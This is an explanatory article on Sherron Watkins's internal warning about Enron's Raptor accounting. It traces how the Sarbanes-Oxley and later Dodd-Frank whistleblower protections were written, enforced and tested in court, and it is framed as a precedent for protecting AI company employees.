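# Sherron Watkins, Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower protections as a precedent for AI policy

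## Watkins's warning and the collapse of Enron, 2001 to 2002

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant and vice president at the Houston energy company Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company's accounts were false. Enron was bankrupt by December. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave employees of listed US companies a federal claim against employers who punish them for reporting fraud. Since 2024 lawmakers and campaigners have used that law as a model for protecting employees of AI companies who report dangers.

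A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger, either internally, to a manager or company lawyer, or externally, to a regulator or the press. Retaliation is harm done to a worker because of the report, such as dismissal, demotion or threats. Employment in the United States is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblowers are therefore protected only where a statute or a court has made an exception.

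Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States, with more than 20,000 employees, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). It began with pipelines and power plants and moved into trading energy contracts. Trading made its earnings swing from quarter to quarter and required large lines of credit, which depended on a good credit rating. Enron's managers therefore worked hard to make the accounts look smooth. One tool was the special purpose entity, a separate company set up for a single transaction. Its debts and losses may stay off its sponsor's accounts if it is independent, which requires an outsider to have money at risk in it.

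### How a Raptor worked

Enron owned stakes in volatile young companies and had already counted their rise in value as income. If the stakes fell in value, it would have to report a loss. A company normally protects itself with a hedge, in which it pays an outsider who promises to cover any fall. From mid-2000 Enron bought such promises from four special purpose entities called the Raptors.

The outside investor in each Raptor was LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. LJM2 put $30 million into each, and Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, counted this as the independent investment the rules required. But Enron had assured LJM2 that it would recover the $30 million, plus about $10 million, within six months, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that this happened with all four Raptors. Each Raptor then held mostly Enron stock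 and contracts for more of it.

An example with invented figures shows the flaw. Enron holds an investment worth $100 million, hedged with a Raptor whose only asset is $100 million of Enron stock. The investment falls to $40 million. The Raptor now owes Enron $60 million, so Enron sets that claim against its loss and reports no loss. Meanwhile Enron's stock has halved, leaving the Raptor with $50 million, $10 million less than it owes. Enron can fill the gap only by handing over more of its own shares, and at the lower price it needs twice as many for each dollar. The $50 million that the Raptor can pay is also Enron's own stock, so Enron's shareholders bear the whole $60 million loss.

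The real Raptors went wrong in this way because the investments and Enron's stock fell together. In March 2001 Enron committed additional shares to prop up the Raptors. The Powers Report, from an inquiry by a special committee of Enron's board, put the losses that the Raptors hid in a single year at almost $1 billion. The report states, "In effect, Enron was hedging risk with itself."

### The warning

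Watkins had spent eight years as an auditor at Andersen before Fastow hired her in 1993. In June 2001, after several other posts at Enron, she went to work directly for him, listing assets that the company might sell. She described what followed at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing in February 2002, transcribed in *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002). The business units sent her analyses in which losses that belonged to the Raptors were coming back to Enron. It took her three or four weeks to see the problem, which others also knew about. Colleagues in the finance group explained the arrangement to her without sounding concerned. Others objected, but after Fastow loudly berated one critic, the subject became off limits.

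Watkins did not confront Fastow or the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, because she thought it would be "a job terminating move" and wanted to find another job first. Skilling resigned on 14 August. Lay took over again as chief executive, called a meeting of all employees for 16 August and invited questions in advance. Watkins wrote him an unsigned one-page letter. Her testimony gives both 14 and 15 August as the date. According to Time's *What Did They Know And...When Did They Know It?*, she dropped it in a box at headquarters the day after Skilling quit.

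In the letter she told Lay that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Investors had bought at $70 or $80 a share, executives had sold at those prices, and the stock was now at $38 or lower. She wrote that quietly reversing the deals at that stage would be like robbing a bank one year and trying to pay it back two years later. She also asked whether employees who had not grown rich could afford to stay (quoted in PBS 2002).

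At the staff meeting, Lay urged anyone who was troubled to come forward. Watkins then gave up her anonymity by showing the letter to Cindy Olson, the head of human resources, who sent her to Lay. While she waited to meet him, she raised her concerns with others. Enron's associate general counsel, Rex Rogers, asked how she could be right when Andersen and Vinson & Elkins, the company's outside law firm, had both approved the structures. The chief risk officer, Rick Buy, said he would rather not see her memos. James Hecker, an Andersen partner and her former mentor, passed her concerns to the team that audited Enron.

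She met Lay on 22 August, for a little over half an hour by her account and about an hour by the law firm's. She brought five memos, seven pages in all, and an analysis of the Raptors by Enron's own risk group, on which she had written "That is the smoking gun." Her main point was that the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million and that Lay should find out who had lost that money. If the loss fell on Enron's shareholders, through a later issue of stock, she argued, the accounts were wrong. She also complained that investors could not see any of this from the published footnote on the deals. She proposed hiring independent lawyers and accountants, and warned against using Vinson & Elkins or Andersen, because each would be judging its own work.

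Watkins alleged that Skilling and Fastow had a handshake deal that LJM would never lose money, and that a cash fee had repaid LJM its whole stake in the Raptors. When the law firm questioned her, she said that both were rumours. LJM2 had in fact recovered its stake with a profit, though Fastow and the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, attributed this to an early transaction in Enron shares and not to a fee. Watkins was right that the stake had been repaid but wrong about how, which is common for an employee who sees part of a scheme from inside.

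Lay promised to look into her concerns. He asked whether she had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of listed companies, or to the press. She had not. He asked for time, and she agreed without setting a deadline.

### The review and the collapse

Enron gave the review to Vinson & Elkins. *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reprints the firm's letter of 15 October 2001, which states the review's limits. The lawyers and Enron's general counsel had agreed not to second-guess Andersen's accounting, analyse each transaction in detail or interview people who had left Enron. The lawyers would ask only whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a wider inquiry. They relied on Andersen and Causey for the accounting, and interviewed both Causey and Fastow twice. Everyone agreed that the accounting treatment was "creative and aggressive",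 but no one they asked thought it improper. Under the heading "bad cosmetics", the lawyers noted a danger of bad publicity and lawsuits, but they saw no need for further investigation by independent counsel and auditors.

Watkins was therefore right to object to the choice of reviewers. The review's restricted scope did as much damage, because the accounting treatment was the whole point of her complaint, as she later told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The letter was also out of date on the most important matter, the accounting for the Raptors. An internal Enron memorandum from September, cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, recorded that Andersen had already changed its opinion on that accounting.

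On 16 October, one day after the letter, Enron announced that closing the Raptors had led to a $710 million charge to earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. The charge reflected investment losses that the Raptors had concealed. The equity cut came from Andersen's admission that an earlier method had broken accounting rules. That same day the lawyers briefed Watkins on their findings. She asked why Enron would undo the deals and write off $1.2 billion if the accounting was appropriate. They told her it was a business decision, made because Lay found the transactions a distraction.

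Watkins saw Lay again on 30 and 31 October and pressed him to correct the accounts for past years. By then the board was forming a special committee, with new lawyers and accountants, that would produce the Powers Report, but it was too late to help the company. Investors were selling, a merger with the rival energy company Dynegy failed, and the rating agencies cut Enron's debt below investment grade. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

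The warning had little effect at Enron. At a meeting in early October, directors heard about an anonymous employee's letter and a large charge from the Raptors, but they told Senate staff that they had left believing the company was on track. One member of the House subcommittee did credit Watkins with the October write-down. Her call to Hecker may have influenced Andersen, whose auditors had her concerns by 23 August and changed their view in September, but the order of events is the only evidence for a link.

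### The email of 24 August

Two days after Watkins met Lay, Jordan, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, emailed Sharon Butcher, a lawyer at Enron, about the employee "who made the sensitive report" (*Confidential Employee Matter*, 2001). Prosecutors later made the email an exhibit at Lay's trial. Jordan first advised on how to keep Watkins at the company. Enron should grant the transfer she had asked for, with comparable pay and duties, keep her report confidential, and tell the people she had accused not to treat her adversely. It should also name an officer to whom she could complain of retaliation. This would protect Enron too, since she would have to complain to that officer before she could resign and sue. But if Enron might still dismiss her for the report, for instance because it found she had made it in bad faith, Jordan advised that it should probably hold back any assurance against retaliation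 for now.

The second half summarized the risks of dismissing employees who report improper accounting. Jordan wrote that Butcher had requested this summary. It began by stating that Texas law "does not currently protect corporate whistleblowers". The state's supreme court had twice declined to let such employees sue, though it had hinted that it might decide otherwise on different facts. The one exception, the Sabine Pilot doctrine, covered workers dismissed for refusing to commit an illegal act. A lawsuit on that ground would give the other side access to Enron's books, go before a jury and cost a great deal, whether or not it had merit. A dismissed employee might also go to the SEC or the tax authorities.

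Watkins reads the email as Lay looking into firing her, and Fox News reported her testimony in 2006 that Enron had considered it. The timing and the reservation about bad faith support her reading. But the email does not mention Lay or show who prompted Butcher's question, which a careful company lawyer might have asked in order to talk a superior out of a dismissal. A partner of Vinson & Elkins testified in 2006 that he had found no sign that anyone sought retaliation, and Watkins herself told Congress in 2002 that Lay "didn't shoot the messenger". The question may also have come from Fastow. Olson told Watkins on 30 August that Fastow wanted her fired and her computer seized, and that his reaction had alarmed both Olson and Lay.

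The email shows that someone at Enron wanted to know the risks of dismissing such an employee, but not that Lay wanted to know or that anyone decided to dismiss her. It is more useful as evidence about the law. In it, a corporate lawyer privately told the company that Texas law gave a person in Watkins's position no claim as a whistleblower. His reasons for caution were expense, exposure and the chance that she would talk to regulators.

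Enron kept Watkins on but moved her to human resources, where, according to Accountancy Age's *Profile* (2003), she ended up in a "non-job" and had to look for work to do. It is hard to tell whether this was retaliation, because the company was collapsing. Her real protection came from publicity. Congressional investigators found her memos among Enron's papers and released them on 14 January 2002, and after that, she said, "it became very hard for Enron to let me go."

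### Was she a whistleblower?

Watkins testified on 14 February 2002, under a subpoena that she had requested because she still worked for Enron. James Greenwood, the subcommittee's chairman, praised her but said that she was not a whistleblower "in the conventional sense". He called her a loyal employee who had tried to make the people in charge face the facts. Another Republican, Cliff Stearns, agreed because she had stayed at the company and raised the matter internally. The Democrats John Dingell and Edward Markey called her a whistleblower.

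Greenwood's view has some merit. Watkins chose not to go outside the company. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that publicity would have hastened the end of a company with 20,000 employees, who might have blamed her, while a quiet correction might have saved it. But for eight weeks after she met Lay, investors went on buying shares without knowing what she knew. She sold about $31,000 of stock in late August and options worth about $17,000 in October. She told the subcommittee that she routinely diversified and that the October sale was a panicked reaction to the attacks of 11 September. In her memo of 30 October she proposed a public relations strategy, which she defended as truthful, in which Lay would admit that he had trusted the wrong people.

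Even so, the narrow definition is a poor way to decide whom to protect. Lay had told his staff to bring their worries to him or his senior managers. An employee who did so ran the same risk of being fired as one who called the SEC, and a law that covered only external reports would not have protected Watkins. Her internal report was whistleblowing under the broader definition given earlier.

### The trial of 2006

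Four years later Watkins testified against Lay in Houston, where he and Skilling were on trial for fraud and conspiracy. NPR (2006) reported that prosecutors wanted her testimony to show that Lay knew his company was in serious trouble and went on misleading investors. On 15 March she told the jury that she had warned him of "a hole in the ship" (CNNMoney, *Enron's whistle blower details sinking ship*, 2006). The Associated Press reported that she also said Lay had "seemed surprised" at their meeting. Her testimony therefore helped the prosecution more with what he said after the meeting on 22 August than with what he knew before it.

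Chip Lewis cross-examined Watkins for Lay. Fox News reported that she sparred with the defence lawyers and often gave long answers when they wanted a yes or a no. She said Fastow's partnerships had "no skin in the game" because they had taken their money out and had no duty to put more in. CNNMoney reported that she also testified that Lay and Skilling knew all about the fraud. She had judged Lay less harshly before Congress in 2002, when she called him a man of integrity whom Skilling, Fastow and two respected firms had duped.

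In 2002, the Powers Report confirmed Watkins's analysis of the Raptors. The jury convicted Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling in May 2006. Lay died that July, before the judge could sentence him.

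## What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave whistleblowers in 2002

On 12 March 2002, a month after Watkins testified to Congress, Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill against corporate fraud. Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. Five days earlier, federal prosecutors had charged Andersen over the destruction of Enron documents. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2002), Leahy presented whistleblower protection as a way to preserve evidence, alongside punishing people who destroy it. The Record's index entry *Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act* also lists a memorandum by Carl Jordan on Enron and whistleblowing, printed that day, which was apparently his email of 24 August 2001 about dismissing employees like Watkins.

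In May, the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the email's passage on Texas law in Senate Report 107-146, *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), and called the email "shocking." The committee wrote that Enron had asked whether it could legally fire the whistleblower but had not considered firing Andersen. Leahy (2003) went further in *Corporate Whistleblower Protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, saying that the email implicitly gave Enron the go-ahead to fire Watkins. Both accounts leave out Jordan's advice on keeping her and his warnings about the cost of a dismissal. But the committee was right about the gap in the law. *The Adequacy of Whistleblower Protection* (2012), an article in a Houston law journal, also concludes that the law at the time would not have protected her.

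The committee added three cases from press reports. A financial adviser at UBS Paine Webber said the firm had fired him for advising clients to sell Enron stock. An Enron risk official said the company had cut him off from financial information after he repeatedly warned about its partnerships. Andersen had apparently removed a partner from the Enron account after he expressed reservations. The committee saw these cases as evidence of a "corporate code of silence" that discouraged people from reporting fraud even inside their own companies. It argued that insiders are often the only firsthand witnesses to a complex fraud, and that their protection should not depend on which state they work in.

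Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, became the provision's coauthor and narrowed it. Under Leahy's version, a whistleblower could sue at once in federal court and had 180 days to bring a claim. An amendment by Grassley, which Leahy cosponsored, sent whistleblowers to the Department of Labor first and cut the deadline to 90 days. It also removed enhanced penalties and a provision on arbitration agreements. As a result, the final Act did not address pre-dispute arbitration agreements, in which workers agree before any dispute to take later claims to a private arbitrator. Grassley and seven other Republicans said they wanted to match the protection Congress had given airline workers in 2000, and that large damages might encourage frivolous claims. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Department would need three more employees to handle the complaints.

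The committee approved the bill unanimously in April. In late June the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, which made wider reform urgent. Leahy and Grassley got their provisions into the larger Sarbanes-Oxley bill on the Senate floor. The Senate approved the final text by 99 votes to 0 on 25 July, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* (2002), and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July. WorldCom probably had little effect on the whistleblower section. Leahy (2002) wrote in *Section-by-Section Analysis and Discussion of the Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act* that this part of the Act followed his committee's bill almost exactly.

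### Whom and what Section 806 protects

Section 806 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* makes an exception to at-will employment. It covers companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, which broadly means companies whose shares or bonds the public can buy. These companies may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against an employee in the terms of employment because of a protected disclosure. The ban also applies to their officers, employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents. The 2002 text does not mention subsidiaries or make clear whether a contractor's own employees can bring a claim, and both omissions later caused disputes.

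A protected disclosure is a report whose subject, recipient and good faith meet the statute's conditions. Under Section 806 the subject must be one of the following:

- mail fraud, wire fraud or bank fraud;
- securities fraud, a crime that the same Act created;
- a violation of any SEC rule or regulation;
- a violation of any federal law on fraud against shareholders.

The violations listed in Section 806 do not include endangering the public. An engineer who reports that a product is unsafe has a claim only if the report also concerns a listed violation, such as the company lying to investors about the product's safety.

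The employee must give the information to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to any member or committee of Congress, or to someone at the company who supervises the employee or has authority to investigate or stop misconduct. Section 806 also protects employees who testify or otherwise help in legal proceedings about the listed violations.

The Act's text does not protect disclosures to the press, although Grassley seems to have thought it did. According to News On 6's *Bush enacts law cracking down on corporate and accounting fraud*, he described the intention as protecting anyone who exposed wrongdoing to Congress, "a media outlet or any other public entity". Leahy's own analysis is evidence against Grassley's view, because he notes there that Section 806 covers only lawful acts and so would not protect the improper publication of trade secrets.

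The White House tried to narrow the second category on the day of the signing. In *Statement on Signing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Bush (2002) declared that the executive branch would read the clause on Congress as referring to authorised investigations. Leahy and Grassley objected that the statute covered reports to "any Member of Congress", and that few whistleblowers know which committee is investigating what. A whistleblower's report often comes before any investigation and may prompt one. In January 2003 the Department of Labor accepted the senators' reading.

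Section 806 protects employees who reasonably believe that the conduct they report is a violation, even if they are mistaken. They don't have to prove a fraud before they can safely report it, as long as a person with the same knowledge could have believed the report. The Senate Judiciary Committee said it intended the ordinary "reasonable person" standard used elsewhere in law, and that a company or agency having acted on the information would be strong evidence that the belief was reasonable. In July, Leahy added that bad faith should not be presumed without specific evidence.

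### How a claim works

An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Department of Labor. The 2002 Act set a deadline of 90 days after the retaliation, and Congress later extended it. The Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration investigates these complaints. If the Department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee may go to a federal district court, which hears the case afresh. Leahy's analysis mentions a jury trial, but the 2002 text does not.

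The Act borrows its test of causation from the airline workers' statute. The employee has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, meaning that it played some part. The employer can still win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, where a party need only show that its account is more likely true than not.

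Suppose an accountant tells her manager that the company is recording false sales. A month later she misses a deadline and the company dismisses her. She meets her burden of proof by showing that her report contributed to the decision, even if the missed deadline mattered more. The company must then show that it would have dismissed her for the deadline alone. Records of other employees dismissed for similar lapses would help, but a manager's unsupported word probably would not be enough. The test favours employees because the employer controls most of the evidence about its motives.

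An employee who wins is entitled to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". This includes reinstatement with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for special damages, such as legal costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorney fees. Section 806 also leaves state law in place, so employees can still use stronger state protections where they exist.

The Act offers no punitive damages, which would punish the employer beyond the employee's loss, and no reward for exposing a fraud. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, a successful whistleblower could already receive between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered, according to *The Adequacy of Whistleblower Protection*. An employee who wins under Section 806 at best returns to the position she would have held if she had kept quiet. One executive's back pay and legal fees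 are a small expense for a company hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, so the threat that a claim will expose the fraud is a stronger deterrent.

### Complaint channels and criminal penalties

Section 301 requires a company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, to set up internal procedures for receiving and handling complaints about accounting and auditing. These procedures must let employees submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee's members must be independent, so they may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. They also choose and oversee the outside auditor, and they can hire their own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense.

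The Act required the SEC to have stock exchanges refuse to list companies that do not comply with Section 301, which is a severe penalty. But the section only requires procedures for handling complaints. It does not set a deadline for answering a complaint, describe an adequate inquiry, or require the committee to pass anything on to the SEC.

Section 1107 makes it a crime to knowingly harm a person, with intent to retaliate, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. Harm includes interfering with the person's job or livelihood. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

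Section 1107 is much broader than Section 806 in that it covers any employer, including a private company, and information about any federal offence. But it does not cover internal reports, and it requires truthful information where Section 806 asks only for a reasonable belief. A prosecutor must also choose to bring the case and prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Even after a conviction, Section 1107 gives the whistleblower no claim to a job or back pay.

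### Applying the Act to Watkins

If the Act had been in force in August 2001, Section 806 would have protected Watkins's report to Lay. Enron was a listed company, and *A History of Corporate Whistleblower Protection Laws* (Watkins, 2021) states that she was on the parent company's payroll in her last year there. False accounts fall under securities fraud law and SEC rules. Lay, as chairman and chief executive, had the authority to investigate misconduct and stop it. Her call to Hecker is a harder case because he worked for Andersen, not Enron.

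Enron could have argued that Watkins's belief was unreasonable, since Andersen and Vinson & Elkins had both approved the structures. That argument would have been weak, because she was a former auditor and had an analysis by Enron's own risk group. She was wrong about how LJM2 had recovered its money, but the reasonable belief test allows for such mistakes. The October write-down would also have supported her, especially if she could show that her report had contributed to it.

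Under Section 806, dismissing Watkins would have been risky for Enron. If the company had dismissed her on 24 August, she would have had until 22 November to complain to the Department of Labor. Olson's account of Fastow's anger would have been good evidence that Watkins's report was a contributing factor, and Enron would have needed clear and convincing evidence of another reason. Jordan had worried that even a weak lawsuit in Texas would expose the company's books, and Section 806 would have made that more likely by giving Watkins a much stronger claim.

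The remedy might still have come too late to be worth much. Even if she had complained on the day of her dismissal, she could not have gone to federal court until late February 2002. Enron had filed for bankruptcy more than eleven weeks earlier, so reinstatement would have meant a job at a bankrupt company.

It is less clear whether Enron's actual treatment of Watkins was retaliation. She recalls that the company moved her from the executive offices on the 49th floor to human resources on the 16th and gave her no real work. The posts it offered her were below her level, and nearly all would have put her under someone close to the suspect deals. Section 806 forbids demotion and other discrimination in the terms of employment, and a vice president left with nothing to do has arguably been demoted even if she keeps her title. Enron would have answered that she had asked for a transfer and that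 the company was falling apart. But Jordan had advised a transfer with comparable duties, and by Watkins's account she did not get one. She would have had a plausible claim, and the outcome would have depended on whether Enron could prove that it would have left her idle even if she had not complained.

Section 806 would not have required Lay to act on Watkins's warning. He could have kept her in her job, commissioned the same narrow review from Vinson & Elkins and complied fully with the law. Section 1107 would not have helped either, because she had not gone to law enforcement.

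Section 301 might have made some difference. Watkins could have sent her memos anonymously to the audit committee, bypassing Lay and Fastow. The committee could then have hired lawyers and accountants with no past work on the Raptors to defend, which is close to what she asked Lay to do. If the audit committee had taken her complaint seriously in August, it could have started the special committee's work two months earlier.

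But Enron's directors were poorly placed to judge the complaint. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that the board had approved the partnerships and waived its conflict-of-interest rules for the executives who ran them. When directors heard about an anonymous employee's letter in October, they did not see a crisis. An audit committee drawn from the same board might have accepted Andersen's assurances, as Vinson & Elkins did. Even a prompt inquiry would probably not have saved Enron, because the losses already existed and disclosing them would have alarmed its lenders. It could still have kept some investors from buying shares that autumn.

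## How the protections worked in practice, 2002 to 2026

Most employees who brought claims under Section 806 in its first years lost. In September 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Department of Labor had ruled for the employee in 17 of 1,273 complaints and dismissed 841. Leahy and Grassley repeated the figures in a letter from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2008) to the Secretary of Labor, Elaine Chao, and wrote that the Department had apparently dismissed "many" of these cases because the employee worked for a subsidiary of a listed company rather than the listed company itself. Fulcrum Inquiry (2008), a consulting firm that summarised the figures that month, wrote that "most" of the dismissals were for this reason, and Watkins later wrote that all 841 were.

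In October 2010 the senators wrote to Chao's successor, Hilda Solis, that the Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of about 1,600 cases. River Cities' Reader (2010) printed the letter below a summary that attributed all the dismissals to the subsidiary rule, but the senators had again attributed only "many" of them to it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper on protecting AI employees, takes its figure from the senators and keeps the word "many".

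The figures from 2008 and 2010 are part of the same running total. The number of complaints upheld stayed at 17 through fiscal years 2006, 2007 and 2008 because the Department of Labor upheld none in those years. The Center for Public Integrity (2010), using the Department's data to the end of June 2010, counted 25 complaints upheld, 1,066 dismissed and 230 settled.

| Counted to | Complaints | Upheld | Dismissed | Source |
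|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 1,273 | 17 | 841 | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| June 2010 | not given | 25 | 1,066 | Center for Public Integrity |
| October 2010 | about 1,600 | not given | over 1,000 | River Cities' Reader |

### Why employees lost

The best evidence on the reasons comes from *Unfulfilled Expectations*, a 2007 study by the law professor Richard Moberly. He collected every Section 806 decision from roughly the Act's first three years, whereas earlier studies of employment law had mostly relied on published court opinions, an unrepresentative fraction of all disputes. There were 470 decisions from the Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates complaints, and 236 from the administrative law judges who hear appeals. Moberly and his assistants coded each decision for more than 100 variables, including the grounds on which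 the employee lost.

OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided (3.6 per cent), and the judges did so in 6 of 93 (6.5 per cent). Airline workers, whose statute supplied the Act's causation test, won 9.8 per cent of their OSHA cases in roughly the same years.

Many employees lost their cases before anyone decided why their employers had punished them. OSHA cited a missed 90-day deadline in 19 per cent of its rulings for employers, and judges cited it in 34 per cent of theirs. In one case, a judge dismissed a complaint as late even though both sides had agreed to delay it while they discussed a settlement. Other employees lost because the Act didn't cover what they had reported. One judge rejected a claim from a worker who had reported the release of sludge water into groundwater, because the report concerned neither fraud nor securities.

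In Moberly's data, the subsidiary rule decided few of OSHA's cases. OSHA found that the Act did not cover the employer in 50 cases, and about a tenth of those involved subsidiaries. That is around five of the 324 rulings for employers in which OSHA gave an identifiable reason. Among the judges it was 10 of 83. The judges grew stricter from late 2004 and OSHA seems to have followed them, so the share probably rose after the study ended. It would have had to rise enormously to account for most of the 841 dismissals.

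When OSHA did rule on causation, it found for the employee in only 10.7 per cent of cases. The judges found for the employee in 55.6 per cent, but they ruled on causation in very few cases. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying a test that Congress had written to favour employees, and he partly blamed the agency's regulations and tight budget. Later audits support his point about resources. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that OSHA had 69 investigators covering 17 statutes, with an average of 16 open cases each. Between a third and a half of the investigators who answered its survey had received no specific training on Sarbanes-Oxley. The Department's inspector general examined investigations under three statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley, for the year to October 2009. About 80 per cent of them lacked at least one essential element, according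 to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*.

Lawyers for employers told the Center for Public Integrity that the claims were weak, and some were. One woman filed under Sarbanes-Oxley after complaining about ventilation at work. In about half of the OSHA cases that Moberly could classify, the employee's report included matters outside the Act's categories. But OSHA also rejected stronger claims. It found no retaliation in the dismissal of Amy Stroupe, a fraud investigator at the bank BB&T who had uncovered a property scheme built with the bank's loans. On appeal, a judge found it "virtually unfathomable" that the bank would fire such an employee over minor issues, and ruled for her. The bank denied wrongdoing and settled.

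### Why settlements blur the win rate

OSHA counts a settlement as a success for the employee. For fiscal 2007, GAO counted 244 completed Sarbanes-Oxley cases, of which 171 were dismissed, 31 were withdrawn and 42 ended in the employee's favour. Since OSHA upheld no complaints that year, the 42 were evidently settlements. Counting them as successes raises the employees' success rate from zero to 17 per cent.

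Settlements may remove the strongest claims, which would make the win rate among the remaining claims look too low. They may also be small payments by employers who want to avoid legal costs or bad publicity. Lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity that some employees got only a letter of recommendation. GAO's review suggests that many settlements were worth more. Payments in the 35 Sarbanes-Oxley settlements that included one averaged $133,575 and ranged from $5,000 to $775,000. Withdrawals are just as hard to interpret, because some employees gave up and others left to sue in federal court.

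### The subsidiary dispute

The Department of Labor replied to the senators' 2008 letter that Section 806 did not mention subsidiaries, although at least three other sections of the Act did. Courts usually presume that Congress intends such differences, and company law treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate. However, the Department had asked its review board to adopt a broader test than most judges were using. Under this "integrated employer" test, the section would cover a subsidiary's workers if the subsidiary and its parent shared management, operations and control over employment.

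Even the broader test left large gaps. John Ambrose was a sales manager at US Foodservice, a distributor with over 29,000 workers. Its Dutch parent company, Royal Ahold, was listed in New York. Ambrose told managers and the SEC that he had overheard signs of insider trading, and he alleged that the company fired him for reporting it. OSHA rejected his complaint because US Foodservice was not itself listed, although federal agencies had been investigating accounting fraud at both companies. The Department argued that Ambrose should lose even under its own preferred test. He settled before the board ruled.

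Leahy and Grassley had argued in their letter that Enron committed its fraud through subsidiaries and shell companies, so Congress could hardly have meant to exclude them. The Department's reading might have left Watkins without a claim if she had written her memos a year or two earlier, because before her last year at Enron her pay came from Enron Finance, Enron International and Enron Broadband.

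### The repairs of 2010

Congress settled the matter in July 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis. Section 929A of the act extended Section 806 to any subsidiary or affiliate whose figures appear in a listed company's consolidated accounts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that the change should not apply to earlier cases. The Department's review board disagreed and applied it to them, holding that this was not retroactive.

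Dodd-Frank made three other changes to Section 806. It doubled the deadline for filing a complaint to 180 days, the minimum Moberly had recommended, and counted it from when the employee learned of the retaliation if that was later. It gave employees who go to federal court a right to a jury trial. It also made pre-dispute arbitration agreements unenforceable for Section 806 claims, which restored protection that Grassley's amendment had removed from the 2002 bill. Moberly had found only four cases that went to arbitration, but an early court decision enforcing such an agreement may have kept other employees from filing at all.

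The Act also created a separate scheme for people who report to the SEC. If their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, they receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue in federal court without going to the Department of Labor, and can recover double back pay. The time limit for suing is at least three years and usually six. The federal appeals courts that have considered the question have held that the ban on arbitration does not cover retaliation claims under this scheme.

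Watkins considers the rewards the most valuable change, because they allow a whistleblower to pay a lawyer. Her own lawyer took her case with no assurance of payment. She reports that the SEC had awarded about $938 million to 179 people by June 2021.

### Rule 21F-17

An employee can bring a retaliation claim only after being punished for reporting. But a strict confidentiality agreement may keep an employee from reporting at all. To address this, the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011. It forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

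The SEC first used the rule to challenge a confidentiality agreement in 2015, in a case against the engineering company KBR. KBR had required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement that they could be fired for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did not know of any employee the statement had silenced or any time KBR had enforced it, but KBR still paid $130,000 and changed the wording.

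The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, which makes it wider than Section 806. But it is narrower in protecting only communication with the SEC about securities law, so an agreement that stops an employee from warning a safety regulator or the press does not violate it. Enforcement also depends on the SEC.

### Contractors and internal reports in the Supreme Court

Dodd-Frank did not settle whether a contractor's employees could use Section 806. The question reached the Supreme Court in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that advised and managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds file reports with the SEC but, like most mutual funds, have no employees. Both alleged retaliation after raising concerns, Lawson about how her employer accounted for costs and Zang about errors in a draft filing.

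The Court ruled six to three that Section 806 protects the employees of a listed company's private contractors and subcontractors. Otherwise, the law would have protected almost nobody in the mutual fund industry and none of the outside accountants and lawyers whose silence had helped Enron. The dissenting justices feared claims from the household staff of company executives. The National Law Review reported predictions that the ruling would increase OSHA's caseload, but there was no lasting surge. OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21* lists 170 completed Sarbanes-Oxley cases in fiscal 2016, 200 in 2017 and 116 in 2021.

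In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed Dodd-Frank's whistleblower protections. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, and the company dismissed him. He missed the 180-day deadline for a Section 806 complaint and sued under Dodd-Frank instead. The justices ruled against him unanimously because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and Somers had not done so before his dismissal.

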